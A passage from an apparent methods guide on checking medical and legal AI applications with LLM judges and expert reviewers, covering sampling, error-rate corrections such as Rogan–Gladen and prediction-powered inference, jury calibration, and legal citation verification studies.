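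DeLucia and colleagues' results suggest that narrow criteria help only if they cover the right content. On MedExpert, the judges used model-written checklists, and their AUC was 0.50 or 0.51, no better than with the broad scales. A model that can't detect what is missing from an answer probably won't put it on a checklist either. On HealthBench, where clinicians wrote the checklists, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.93. The HealthBench figures are inflated because GPT-4.1 had used the same checklists to produce the "correct" verdicts, and the researchers rightly excluded them from their main findings. Still, the figures show that different models apply an explicit checklist in much the same way.

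Disagreement among the experts also limits how well a judge can match them. If two clinicians often give the same answer different scores, no judge can match both. This only partly explains the low figures in the Rwandan study and in *MedHELM*, because the judges in the Rwandan study agreed with clinicians less than the clinicians agreed with each other. It also doesn't explain why every judge overlooked demographic bias. A lack of local knowledge explains that failure better, and neither a yes-or-no format nor a panel whose members agree more often would supply that knowledge.

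The evidence best fits the view that LLM judges are reliable when an expert has already specified what to look for, and much less reliable when no expert has. But none of these studies varied one factor at a time, and they used different models, languages and statistics. A hospital can run a small test of this explanation on its own application by having the judge score the same 200 held-out outputs twice, once with only the general rubric and once with the experts' list of essential facts for each case. If the list greatly improves the judge's sensitivity, the experts' time is better spent writing such lists than training another judge.

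## Dividing the work and correcting the scores

Even a judge that agrees well with the experts makes mistakes, so the team has to decide which outputs the experts will also read. To catch unsafe outputs before they reach a patient, experts should read the ones most likely to be unsafe. To measure how often the application fails, they should read a random sample, because a sample of suspicious outputs would overstate the failure rate. Most teams need to do both, and using one set of readings for the other purpose causes problems.

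### Four ways to combine the model and the experts

| Arrangement | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The judge scores everything and experts score a random sample | Measures the failure rate and the judge's errors | Finds few of the individual failures |
| The judge flags outputs and experts read those | Finds many failures with less reading | Nobody sees the failures that the judge misses |
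| Experts read every severe or uncertain case | Puts expert time where an error would do most harm | Someone has to define "severe" and "uncertain" |
| Experts and the judge both score everything | Allows the most complete comparison | Saves no expert time |

Scoring every output twice makes sense for small sets, such as the held-out outputs for checking a judge or 300 emergencies used for a hard gate. Individual readers missed most of the errors in Cecil and Freedman's study, so a judge can help as an extra reader even where experts read every output. But reading 10,000 outputs just once, at ten minutes each, would take experts 1,667 hours.

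### How rare failures affect the workload

Suppose an application writes 10,000 summaries, of which 500 (5%) are unsafe. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.839 and a specificity of 0.752, the rates that Aali and colleagues measured for their fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. It flags about 420 of the unsafe summaries and misses 80. It also wrongly flags 24.8% of the 9,500 safe ones, or 2,356. Experts therefore have 2,776 flagged summaries to read, and only 15% of those are unsafe.

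That is still a real saving. The experts would spend about 463 hours to find 84% of the unsafe summaries, whereas the same number of summaries picked at random would contain only 28% of them. (A judge can also save nothing, as DeLucia and colleagues found when LLM judges looked for omissions.)

In the next table, the judge's error rates stay the same and only the share of unsafe outputs changes. In the first row, that share is roughly the same as in the test used to measure the error rates.

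| Unsafe outputs among 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 (56%) | 4,698 | 902 | 1,091 | 81% |
| 500 (5%) | 420 | 80 | 2,356 | 15% |
| 100 (1%) | 84 | 16 | 2,455 | 3% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 2 | 2,478 | 0.3% |

Once failures are rare, making the application safer hardly reduces the number of outputs experts have to read, because nearly all the flagged outputs are safe. At a failure rate of 0.1%, experts would read almost 2,500 summaries to find eight bad ones. Experts who find so few failures are likely to start dismissing flags without much thought, so the judge's sensitivity is an upper limit on the share of failures that the judge and experts catch together.

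A judge with higher specificity cuts the workload but may miss more unsafe summaries. The fine-tuned GPT-4o from the same study would raise only 893 false alarms and save about 248 hours of reading, but it would miss 104 unsafe summaries instead of 80. That could be acceptable if the missed errors are mostly confusing wording, but dangerous if they are omitted drug allergies.

### Why experts must also read unflagged outputs

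Experts who read only flagged outputs learn how many of the flags are right, but not how many errors the evaluator missed. Their results would look the same if there were 800 misses instead of 80. In an extreme case from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the automated judge flagged nothing in one batch, and human reviewers then confirmed 23 defects.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain it with a hypothetical cancer scan of 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of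 91%.

But each group's biopsy results have to be scaled up to the whole group. Biopsies found cancer in 50 of the 75 patients tested after an abnormal scan, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. They found cancer in 5 of the 40 tested after a normal scan, which suggests about 50 among all 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore found about 67 of 117 cancers, so its sensitivity is only 57%. Its specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

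The same calculation works for the summaries. If experts read all 2,776 flagged summaries and a random 200 of the 7,224 unflagged ones, each of the 200 stands for about 36 unflagged summaries. Finding two unsafe summaries among the 200 would imply 72 misses and a sensitivity of 85%. This estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the count, since finding one would imply 92% and finding four would imply 74%. Even if the experts found none, up to 1.5% of the unflagged summaries could be unsafe by the rule of three, or 108 misses.

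Cronin and Vickers show that standard corrections can't remove this instability when there are few misses to count. The remedy is a larger sample. Reading 1,000 unflagged summaries would take another 167 hours and should turn up about 11 unsafe ones, which would put sensitivity between 75% and 91%. A team that doesn't have the time should report the wide range, since a smaller sample can still reveal a judge that misses many unsafe summaries.

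A computer should pick the sample, because experts asked to "look at a few others" will tend to choose interesting ones. Experts should also see flagged and unflagged outputs mixed in one queue, without the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which biases people's labels towards that verdict.

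### Choosing the severe and uncertain cases

The safest way to select severe cases is by topic, using a fixed rule that doesn't depend on how the judge rates the answer. For example, a hospital could send experts every test conversation about chest pain, suicide or a child's dose. If 2% of 10,000 conversations concern an emergency, reading all 200 takes about 33 hours. The judge's severity ratings are a useful addition, but a judge that misses an overdose will also rate the answer as harmless.

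Uncertain cases are harder to find. Asking the judge how confident it is can fail badly. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra written descriptions of 500 loaded three-sided dice and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the bias, and 15 when the description was informative enough for nearly perfect predictions. Picking the cases with low confidence worked no better than picking at random.

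Lail also separates two reasons for uncertainty. The judge may be unable to predict what experts would decide, or the experts may disagree among themselves. Collecting more expert scores reduces only the first kind. Lail's method uses existing labels to estimate how far to trust the judge on each item, then sends experts the items where the first kind of uncertainty seems highest. In a test on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, choosing items this way removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty.

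However, the much simpler rule of choosing the items with the fewest labels so far did about as well. A hospital might adapt this rule by sending experts the kinds of question they have scored least often, though this goes beyond the experiment, which counted labels on individual items and used no medical text. The method is also designed to predict expert opinion, not to protect patients. If experts are known to disagree about whether a swollen leg can wait until tomorrow, more scores won't settle the question, but a person still has to decide what the application should do.

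Another option is to send experts the cases on which two models disagree. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tried this on patients' messages. The models were fairly reliable when they agreed that a patient could manage at home, but not when they agreed that a clinician should review the message urgently. The test set had only 26 emergencies, too few to say much about the most dangerous category. The study's estimate of the benefit is an upper limit because it assumes that clinicians are always right about the cases they receive, which are more ambiguous than average.

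### Recovering the failure rate from the flag rate

In the example, the judge flagged 27.8% of the summaries although only 5% were unsafe. If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can work out the unsafe rate from the flagged rate.

The flag rate has two parts. Unsafe outputs contribute their share θ multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, and safe outputs contribute theirs, 1 − θ, multiplied by the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity:

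flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ and gets a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the example's numbers, this is (0.2776 + 0.752 − 1) / (0.839 + 0.752 − 1) = 0.0296 / 0.591, or 5%.

The formula's main advantage is that the expert-scored outputs can contain a different share of unsafe ones than the outputs under test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that the formula remains unbiased despite this difference, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets.

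That condition often fails. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, so their error rates depend on how common those cases are. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each in a study of hospital patients with clear infections and healthy-looking controls, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first pair of figures, but 50% based on the second.

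A judge may have the same problem if its error rates were measured on planted errors, because an application's natural errors may be subtler. The table shows how the estimate changes when the true failure rate is 5% and the team assumes a specificity of 0.752, but the judge's real specificity on the hospital's outputs is different.

| Real specificity | Flag rate | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
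| 0.70 | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| 0.752 | 27.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.78 | 25.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 23.2% | −2.7% |

An error of less than three percentage points in specificity is enough to lower the estimate from 5% to 0.5%. Sensitivity matters much less here because it affects only the unsafe outputs, which are few. If the true sensitivity were 0.739 instead of 0.839, the estimate would fall only to 4.2%. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that when a test moves to a setting with less disease, its specificity typically rises and its sensitivity falls. Both changes lower the estimate, so a hospital that borrows error rates from a test set full of unsafe outputs will probably think its application is safer than it is.

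A negative estimate is at least an obvious warning. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* got negative values for three of its four estimates on one dataset, where the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero, a common convention that can make a mismatch look like a good result. But it handles uncertainty well. It measured the error rates on 164 expert-labelled pairs, used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, and repeatedly resampled both the papers and the error rates to find how much the result could vary.

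The formula also fails when a judge never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, the flag rate was zero, so the corrected failure rate was zero or below despite the 23 confirmed defects.

Even when the mix of cases is right, the correction can be very imprecise. The specificity of 0.752 comes from roughly 370 safe outputs. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the 5% estimate then has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so the true failure rate could be from 0 to 12%.

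A hospital would get a more precise estimate of the failure rate by ignoring the judge and counting only the experts' verdicts. If experts score 500 random summaries, their scores estimate a 5% failure rate to within 1.9 percentage points. If the team instead uses those 500 scores to measure the judge's error rates and then corrects the judge's flag rate on all 10,000 summaries, the margin is about 6.5 points.

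Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats experts who score the same number of outputs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when half the outputs fail and, by the same formula, above about 96% when 5% fail. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. So the correction is useful when the only expert scores available are someone else's, but it's a poor way to use new expert scores if failures are rare.

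Comparing two versions of an application is even riskier, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the formula's denominator for each version separately. The denominator is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge's value was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. Using one set of error rates for both models can reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's tests it gave a confident result in favour of the worse model. A hospital that measured its judge on version A should therefore have experts score some of version B's outputs before it announces an improvement.

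### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed error rates by having experts score a random sample of the outputs under test. The judge scores a large set, and both the judge and the experts score the sample. The estimate is

judge's average on the large set + average of (expert's score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose the judge passes 88% of 2,000 outputs. On a separate random sample of 200 outputs, the judge passes 87% and the experts pass 82%. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 2,000 outputs is 88 − 5 = 83%.

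The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree about individual outputs. If they disagree on 7% of the sample, the differences have a variance of 0.07 − 0.05² = 0.0675, and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 2,000 + 0.0675 / 200) = 0.039

or 3.9 points. The experts' 200 scores alone would give 82% with a margin of 5.3 points. To reach 3.9 without the judge, they would have to score about 378 outputs, so the judge saves nearly 30 hours of their time.

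If the disagreement is 15% instead of 7%, the margin grows to about 5.5 points and the judge adds nothing. Running the judge on more outputs hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 expert scores. With 7% disagreement, going from 2,000 outputs to 20,000 lowers the margin only from 3.9 points to 3.6.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less useful. In Fiedler's notation, the estimate is the experts' average on the sample plus λ times the difference between the judge's two averages. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. At 15% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.45, which brings the margin down to around 4.8 points, slightly better than with experts alone. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ also degraded much less than the Rogan–Gladen formula as the judges got worse.

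Weighting helps little when a judge raises many false alarms about rare failures. The judge in the 10,000-summary example disagrees with the experts on 24% of outputs. With λ = 1, using it would double the margin of error, and even the best λ would narrow the margin by only about 4% compared with experts alone. It is still quite useful for finding unsafe summaries, so a team has reason to keep it even though it adds little precision.

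There is probably a limit to how much any judge can add. Lail cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, from a paper whose title says that an LLM judge "won't beat twice the data". The better judge above nearly doubled the data, making 200 expert scores worth about 378.

The method depends on the sample being random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions assume earlier results did not influence which cases people scored, although newer ones relax this. The expert scores for flagged outputs would therefore give the wrong correction unless the team weighted each score according to its output's chance of selection. Lee and colleagues also show that the correction becomes biased if the sample and the large set have different failure rates. Drawing both from the same batch is an easy way to prevent this.

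### Calibrating a jury in South Africa

Many medical rubrics use a scale instead of pass or fail, and the usual problem with these is a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed medical study of how to correct this. It used patient records from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg.

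Panels of two specialists studied 300 cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. They then scored one LLM's diagnosis per case, plus 30 diagnoses by the hospital's ward doctors. They rated each from 1 to 5 on the diagnosis, the differential diagnosis (the list of other possible conditions), clinical reasoning and patient safety, but did not score the ward doctors' reasoning because it was not on record. A companion paper, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), puts the panels' cost at about $40 per case.

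The main evaluation covered 3,034 diagnoses, 2,734 by ten LLMs and 300 by the ward doctors, which was far too many for the panels to score. The researchers used a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and averaged their three scores. On the 330 diagnoses that the panels had also scored, the jury's scores were 0.9 to 1.3 points lower, depending on the quality being scored. The jury still ranked the diagnoses in a similar order to the panels, with a rank correlation of 0.68 for the main diagnosis score.

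Adding a point to each of the jury's scores would be the simplest fix, but a judge may be far too strict about bad answers and only slightly too strict about good ones. Isotonic regression lets the correction vary, on the one condition that a higher raw score never leads to a lower corrected score. Here is an invented example, with equal numbers of answers at each raw score:

| Judge's raw score | Experts' average for those answers | Corrected score |
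|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The experts' averages for 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average and leaves everything else unchanged. Rouillard and colleagues fitted twelve such curves, one for each combination of model and quality. They tested the curves by repeatedly fitting them to four-fifths of the data and applying them to the rest.

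Calibration removed the average gap between the jury and the panels, as intended. The typical error on the diagnosis score fell from 1.4 points to 1.0, and weighted kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.54. The safety score improved less, ending with an error of 1.3 points and a kappa of 0.36. So the corrected scores give much better averages, but an individual safety score can still be far from the panel's.

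Bassett and colleagues report that calibration also shrank the gap between the best and worst of the ten LLMs and the ward doctors from 29% to 13%, because raising a strict jury's scores pushes them towards the maximum of 5. Any cut-off also has to change. In the invented example, a rule that sends every score of 2 or less to an expert would send none after the correction, since even a raw score of 1 becomes 2.1.

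The jury's ranking of eight diagnosing systems already agreed well with the panels' ranking before calibration, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78, and afterwards tau was 0.82. That improvement is too small to mean anything, because eight systems make 28 pairs and reversing one pair changes tau by 0.07. In the caption of the paper's ranking chart, the figures for the individual jury models go down, from at least 0.86 to at least 0.79. The study supports the claim that the jury could rank these systems with or without calibration.

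Four of the ten LLMs in the main evaluation, including the top-ranked GPT-5.1, had no expert-scored diagnoses. The researchers had calibrated the jury on 23 mostly older models, so the corrected scores for those four depend on the jury being equally strict with older and newer models alike. Fiedler's results are a reason to check that assumption. One reassuring sign is that the jury's members didn't favour models from their own companies by more than 0.04 points.

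### Severe errors in the South African study

Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe errors, cases where the panel gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and another evaluator scored it at least 3 points higher. The jury's rate was 4.2%, compared with 16.7% for second expert panels that rescored 30 of the diagnoses. The researchers calculate a 96.3% probability that the jury's true rate is lower than the second panels'.

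These figures come from very few cases. The percentages imply that the jury erred on about 4 of 95 dangerous diagnoses, and the second panels on 2 of 12, or even 1 of 6. If the panels erred on 2 of 12, changing a single verdict would move their error rate to 8% or 25%, and an exact test of the difference between the jury and the panels gives a p-value of about 0.13. The comparison is encouraging for the jury but weak evidence that LLMs are safer judges than doctors.

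Some of the jury's errors weren't clearly its fault. In one case, the panel had marked a diagnosis as dangerous for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it. In another, the danger depended on the patient's age, which the jury wasn't given. Adding the age to the prompt would be an easy improvement.

The jury's members often made the same mistakes. At least one member made a severe error in eight cases, and in five of those a majority did. If their errors had been independent, two or more would have been wrong together in fewer than one case. Averaging the scores left the jury with severe errors in four cases, no better than o3 alone, at 3.2%. For hard gates, a team should have an expert review any output that even one member rates as dangerous, because an average can hide the one correct warning.

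The main limit on the result is that the jury was given the panel's own diagnosis. (Rouillard and colleagues write that it was also given the panel's reasoning, while Bassett and colleagues write that it wasn't.) The jury had to compare two diagnoses, which is far easier than diagnosing a patient from their records. Two specialists still had to diagnose every case first. The jury saved effort after that because it could score ten LLMs against the same 300 expert diagnoses. This suits a hospital comparing many versions of an application on a fixed set of cases, but it doesn't show that the jury could check advice about a patient whom no expert has assessed.

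In one test, the jury did work without an expert's answer. The researchers had it compare LLMs' diagnoses with the ward doctors', then used the cases with the most worrying differences as 161 of the study's 300. The expert panels were more likely to disagree with the ward when the jury's safety score was worse, so this was a sensible way to direct the experts' time. The panels disagreed with the ward in 137 of the 300 cases (46%), but that isn't the ward's error rate, because more than half of the cases were chosen because they looked wrong. An estimate of that rate would have to start from the other 139 cases, which the researchers drew largely at random.

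## Applying the method to legal applications

Fixed rules, LLM judges and experts can share the work of testing a legal application much as they do in medicine, but they check different things. The right answer to a legal question can vary by state and change with a new ruling, whereas ibuprofen interacts with warfarin the same way everywhere. Lawyers also support their claims with authorities, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions, which testers can look up.

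### Who or what does each check

| Check | Evaluator | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited authority exist? | Database lookup | The answer is yes or no, and a lookup is cheap |
| Is it still good law? | Citator (a service that records how later courts treated a case), then a lawyer for anything it flags | A later court may have overruled the case on only one point |
| Does it come from the right jurisdiction? | Lookup for the court, lawyer for which law governs | The court's name is a fact, but the governing law can be in dispute |
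| Was it the law on the relevant date? | Lookup for the dates, lawyer for which date matters | An old lease may depend on the statute as it stood at signing |
| Does it support the point? | LLM judge for a first pass, then a lawyer | Someone has to read and understand the source |
| Does the advice suit the client? | Lawyer | It depends on facts and aims that the question may leave out |

A database lookup can't always settle whether a citation is valid. CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, doesn't hold every case. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave AI agents excerpts from legal briefs that included 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. If a lookup finds nothing, the tester should try a second database or ask a person before failing the output. CourtListener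 also doesn't record whether a case is still good law, and free databases often lack official page numbers, so a serious test of US legal research needs a commercial service such as Westlaw or LexisNexis. Testing is easier in Canada, which has a free database that is nearly complete for cases after 2001.

An answer can also be wrong even when the citator correctly marks the case it cites as sound. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes such an answer about abortion law from Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research assistant. No court had overturned the cited case, but the answer relied on that case's description of an older decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

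### One answer with five citations

This worked example is based on another of Lexis+ AI's errors. Suppose a California lawyer asks whether the police could search a client's car for identity documents without a warrant because the client had failed to produce a driving licence at a traffic stop. The application answers that they could, and cites five cases. The first three cases below are real, and the other two are invented.

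| Citation | What the answer cites it for | Exists? | Good law? | Binding in California? | Supports the point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *People v. Lopez* (California, 2019) | Police may search the car for identity documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| *In re Arturo D.* (California, 2002) | The same rule | Yes | **No** | No longer | Yes |
| *Knowles v. Iowa* (US Supreme Court, 1998) | A speeding ticket alone doesn't justify a full search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
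| A California appeal decision from 2021 | The rule extends to locked compartments | **No** | – | – | – |
| A Texas appeal decision | Such searches must be brief | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |

Four of the five authorities exist, so a test that checked only for invented cases would score this answer at 80%, but only *Knowles* passes every check. Lookups catch the invented case, the Texas case and *Arturo D.*, which *Lopez* overruled.

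The *Lopez* citation passes every lookup, but it is the most damaging of the five errors because the court held the opposite of what the answer claims. An LLM judge might also accept it, since an opinion that rejects a rule usually describes the rule first. It probably helps to have the LLM judge first quote the passage where the court decides the point, then compare it with the answer.

A lawyer still needs to assess the client's position after the citations are corrected. Under *Lopez* the police need some other justification for the search, which may depend on whether the client consented or was under arrest. The question mentioned neither, so a good application would ask about both.

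### Real cases that don't support the point

LLM judges are good at detecting citations to the wrong case but much worse at detecting citations to the wrong part of the right case. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, corrupted genuine citations from US court opinions and briefs, then gave each passage and the cited text to fourteen model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the citation led to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

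The models mostly accepted a page because it was on the same topic. In about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 wrote in its explanation that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there, which could easily reassure a busy lawyer. Most of the passages contained a direct quotation, and in 92% of the quotations GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A simple text search would have caught many of the missed errors, although it would have to allow for the brackets and omissions that lawyers use when quoting.

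Telling the models to check the cited page more strictly helped them catch more wrong pages, but it also made them flag more valid citations. On court opinions, GPT-5's sensitivity to wrong pages rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. In a document with 40 citations, two of them to the wrong page, GPT-5 would wrongly flag about six of the 38 good ones and catch one or two of the bad ones, so a lawyer would have about eight passages to read instead of 40. But if its misses are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one bad citation goes unflagged (1 − 0.688²). The lawyer should therefore also read every authority the argument depends on, flagged or not.

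A wrong page number is usually a smaller fault than a misstated ruling, and some of Verma's "wrong" pages may have supported the point by chance. Three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with the labels 84% to 88% of the time. Liu and colleagues tested misstated rulings directly, with an agent that could search legal databases and the web. Using GPT-5, the agent caught 83% of misstated rulings, 95% of altered quotations and 53% of wrong page numbers, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, was correct in 76% of its flags but caught only 63% of the errors overall. About a quarter of the citations in that test contained an error, so flags would be less reliable on ordinary legal work, where errors are rarer. Newer models may do better on both measures.

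### The Stanford study of 2024

The best-known error rates for commercial legal research tools, now out of date, come from Magesh and colleagues. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or a date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise scored every response by hand. A fourth labeller rescored 48 responses without seeing the original labels, and agreement between the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.77.

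| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

A response counted as "hallucinated" here if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, so the term covers more than invented cases. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Westlaw's tool got the holdings of several cases backwards, and one of its answers described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court, which is impossible.

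The figures don't measure how often a typical user would have encountered an error. The researchers chose many questions to probe known weaknesses, and a single false statement counted against a whole response. That rule put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

Both companies have since released newer products, Lexis's Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel in August 2025, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*. However, beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in *U.S. v. Farris*, in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. One brief isn't enough to estimate the error rate, and no public study seems to have repeated the Stanford test on the current versions.

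### The Vals reports

The closest thing to a successor is two reports from Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems. The first, from February 2025, compared products from four vendors (Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow) with lawyers working without AI. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) lists the seven tasks: extracting data from documents, answering questions about them, summarising them, redlining (editing contracts), analysing transcripts, building chronologies, and searching EDGAR, the US database of company filings. The lawyers beat the AI tools at redlining and EDGAR research, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Only one AI product attempted the EDGAR task.

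The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* on legal research, appeared in October 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions on US law with reference answers, and Vals AI did not show the vendors the questions. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers answered the questions. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing their source. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked every score of zero. Accuracy counted for 50% of the total, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

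The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, while the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT matched the legal products' average of 80%. The legal products scored an average of six points higher for their sources, except on questions that needed the latest information, where ChatGPT's web search gave it the advantage. Scores were an average of 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

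This is good evidence that AI products could answer direct research questions about as well as the lawyers in the study, or somewhat better, but weaker evidence that they were better researchers. The lawyers lost points because their shorter answers left out parts of the reference answer, but they scored zero less often. Each question also named the jurisdiction to search, so the test skipped one of the harder steps. Vals AI's breakdown is also inconsistent with the actual gap in scores. It reports that the AI products won on 75% of questions by an average of 31 points and that the lawyers' wins averaged nine points, which would put AI about 21 points ahead, roughly three times the actual gap.

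The choice of products is a bigger problem for buyers, because Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication and some of those vendors are its customers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. A published ranking that vendors can leave will tend to make the industry look better than it is. Law firms also most need to know how many answers misstated a case, which an average score doesn't show.

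### How Singapore tested GPT-Legal

IMDA and the Singapore Academy of Law built GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises judgments and answers questions about Singapore law. IMDA describes three kinds of test for the tool's summaries.

The cheapest measure was ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. These scores show whether the summary uses normal legal wording, but as with the polyp reports, one wrong word, such as "dismissed" instead of "allowed", hardly lowers them.

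The developers therefore added their own version of FactScore, which checks whether the judgment supports each sentence of the summary. Like other grounding checks, this can miss omissions, so people also assessed whether the summaries were factual and adequate.

As a result of the tests, the product now highlights paragraphs that the judgment supports only weakly, marks names that don't appear in the judgment, and lets the reader jump to matching passages. These features matter because LawNet, the academy's research platform, offers 15,454 such summaries, far more than lawyers could have checked by hand. IMDA's account includes no scores, so it is useful as a design to copy but not as evidence of the summaries' accuracy.

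Answering questions is harder to test than summarising, because no single document contains the answer. Resaro, a testing company, examined LawNet's question-answering system and concluded that general-purpose synthetic test data doesn't suit law. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* explains that newer decisions can supersede older ones and that a small change in a question's framing can change the correct answer. A legal test case should therefore state the jurisdiction, the date and the key facts, unless the test is meant to check whether the application asks for them. Resaro used an LLM judge and had human experts validate the results, but its summary doesn't report how often the judge and the experts agreed.

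### Evaluators built for law

Few fine-tuned legal evaluators exist, and none has evidence comparable to MedVAL's or PrecepTron's. LeMAJ, the best-documented evaluator built for law, relies mainly on prompting. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. The lawyers mostly checked it assertion by assertion and then looked for omissions. LeMAJ follows the same steps. It splits an answer about a contract into claims, labels each correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and then identifies any important points the answer omits. It needs the contract but no reference answer.

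LeMAJ's correctness scores had a correlation of 0.70 with lawyers' scores on a public set of 170 answers, but only 0.26 on the company's own contracts. Part of the difference is probably due to the 20 wrong or partly wrong answers that the researchers wrote by hand and added to the public set, since obvious errors are easier to find. LeMAJ also gave the same correctness grade as the lawyers on 95% of the private answers, but typically more than 90% of answers were fully correct, so an evaluator that marked every answer correct would have agreed with the lawyers almost as often.

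LeMAJ splits each answer into claims. When two lawyers scored these claims instead of whole answers, their agreement on correctness rose from 77% to 88%. Their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%, so splitting answers did little to help them agree on what a client needs to know.

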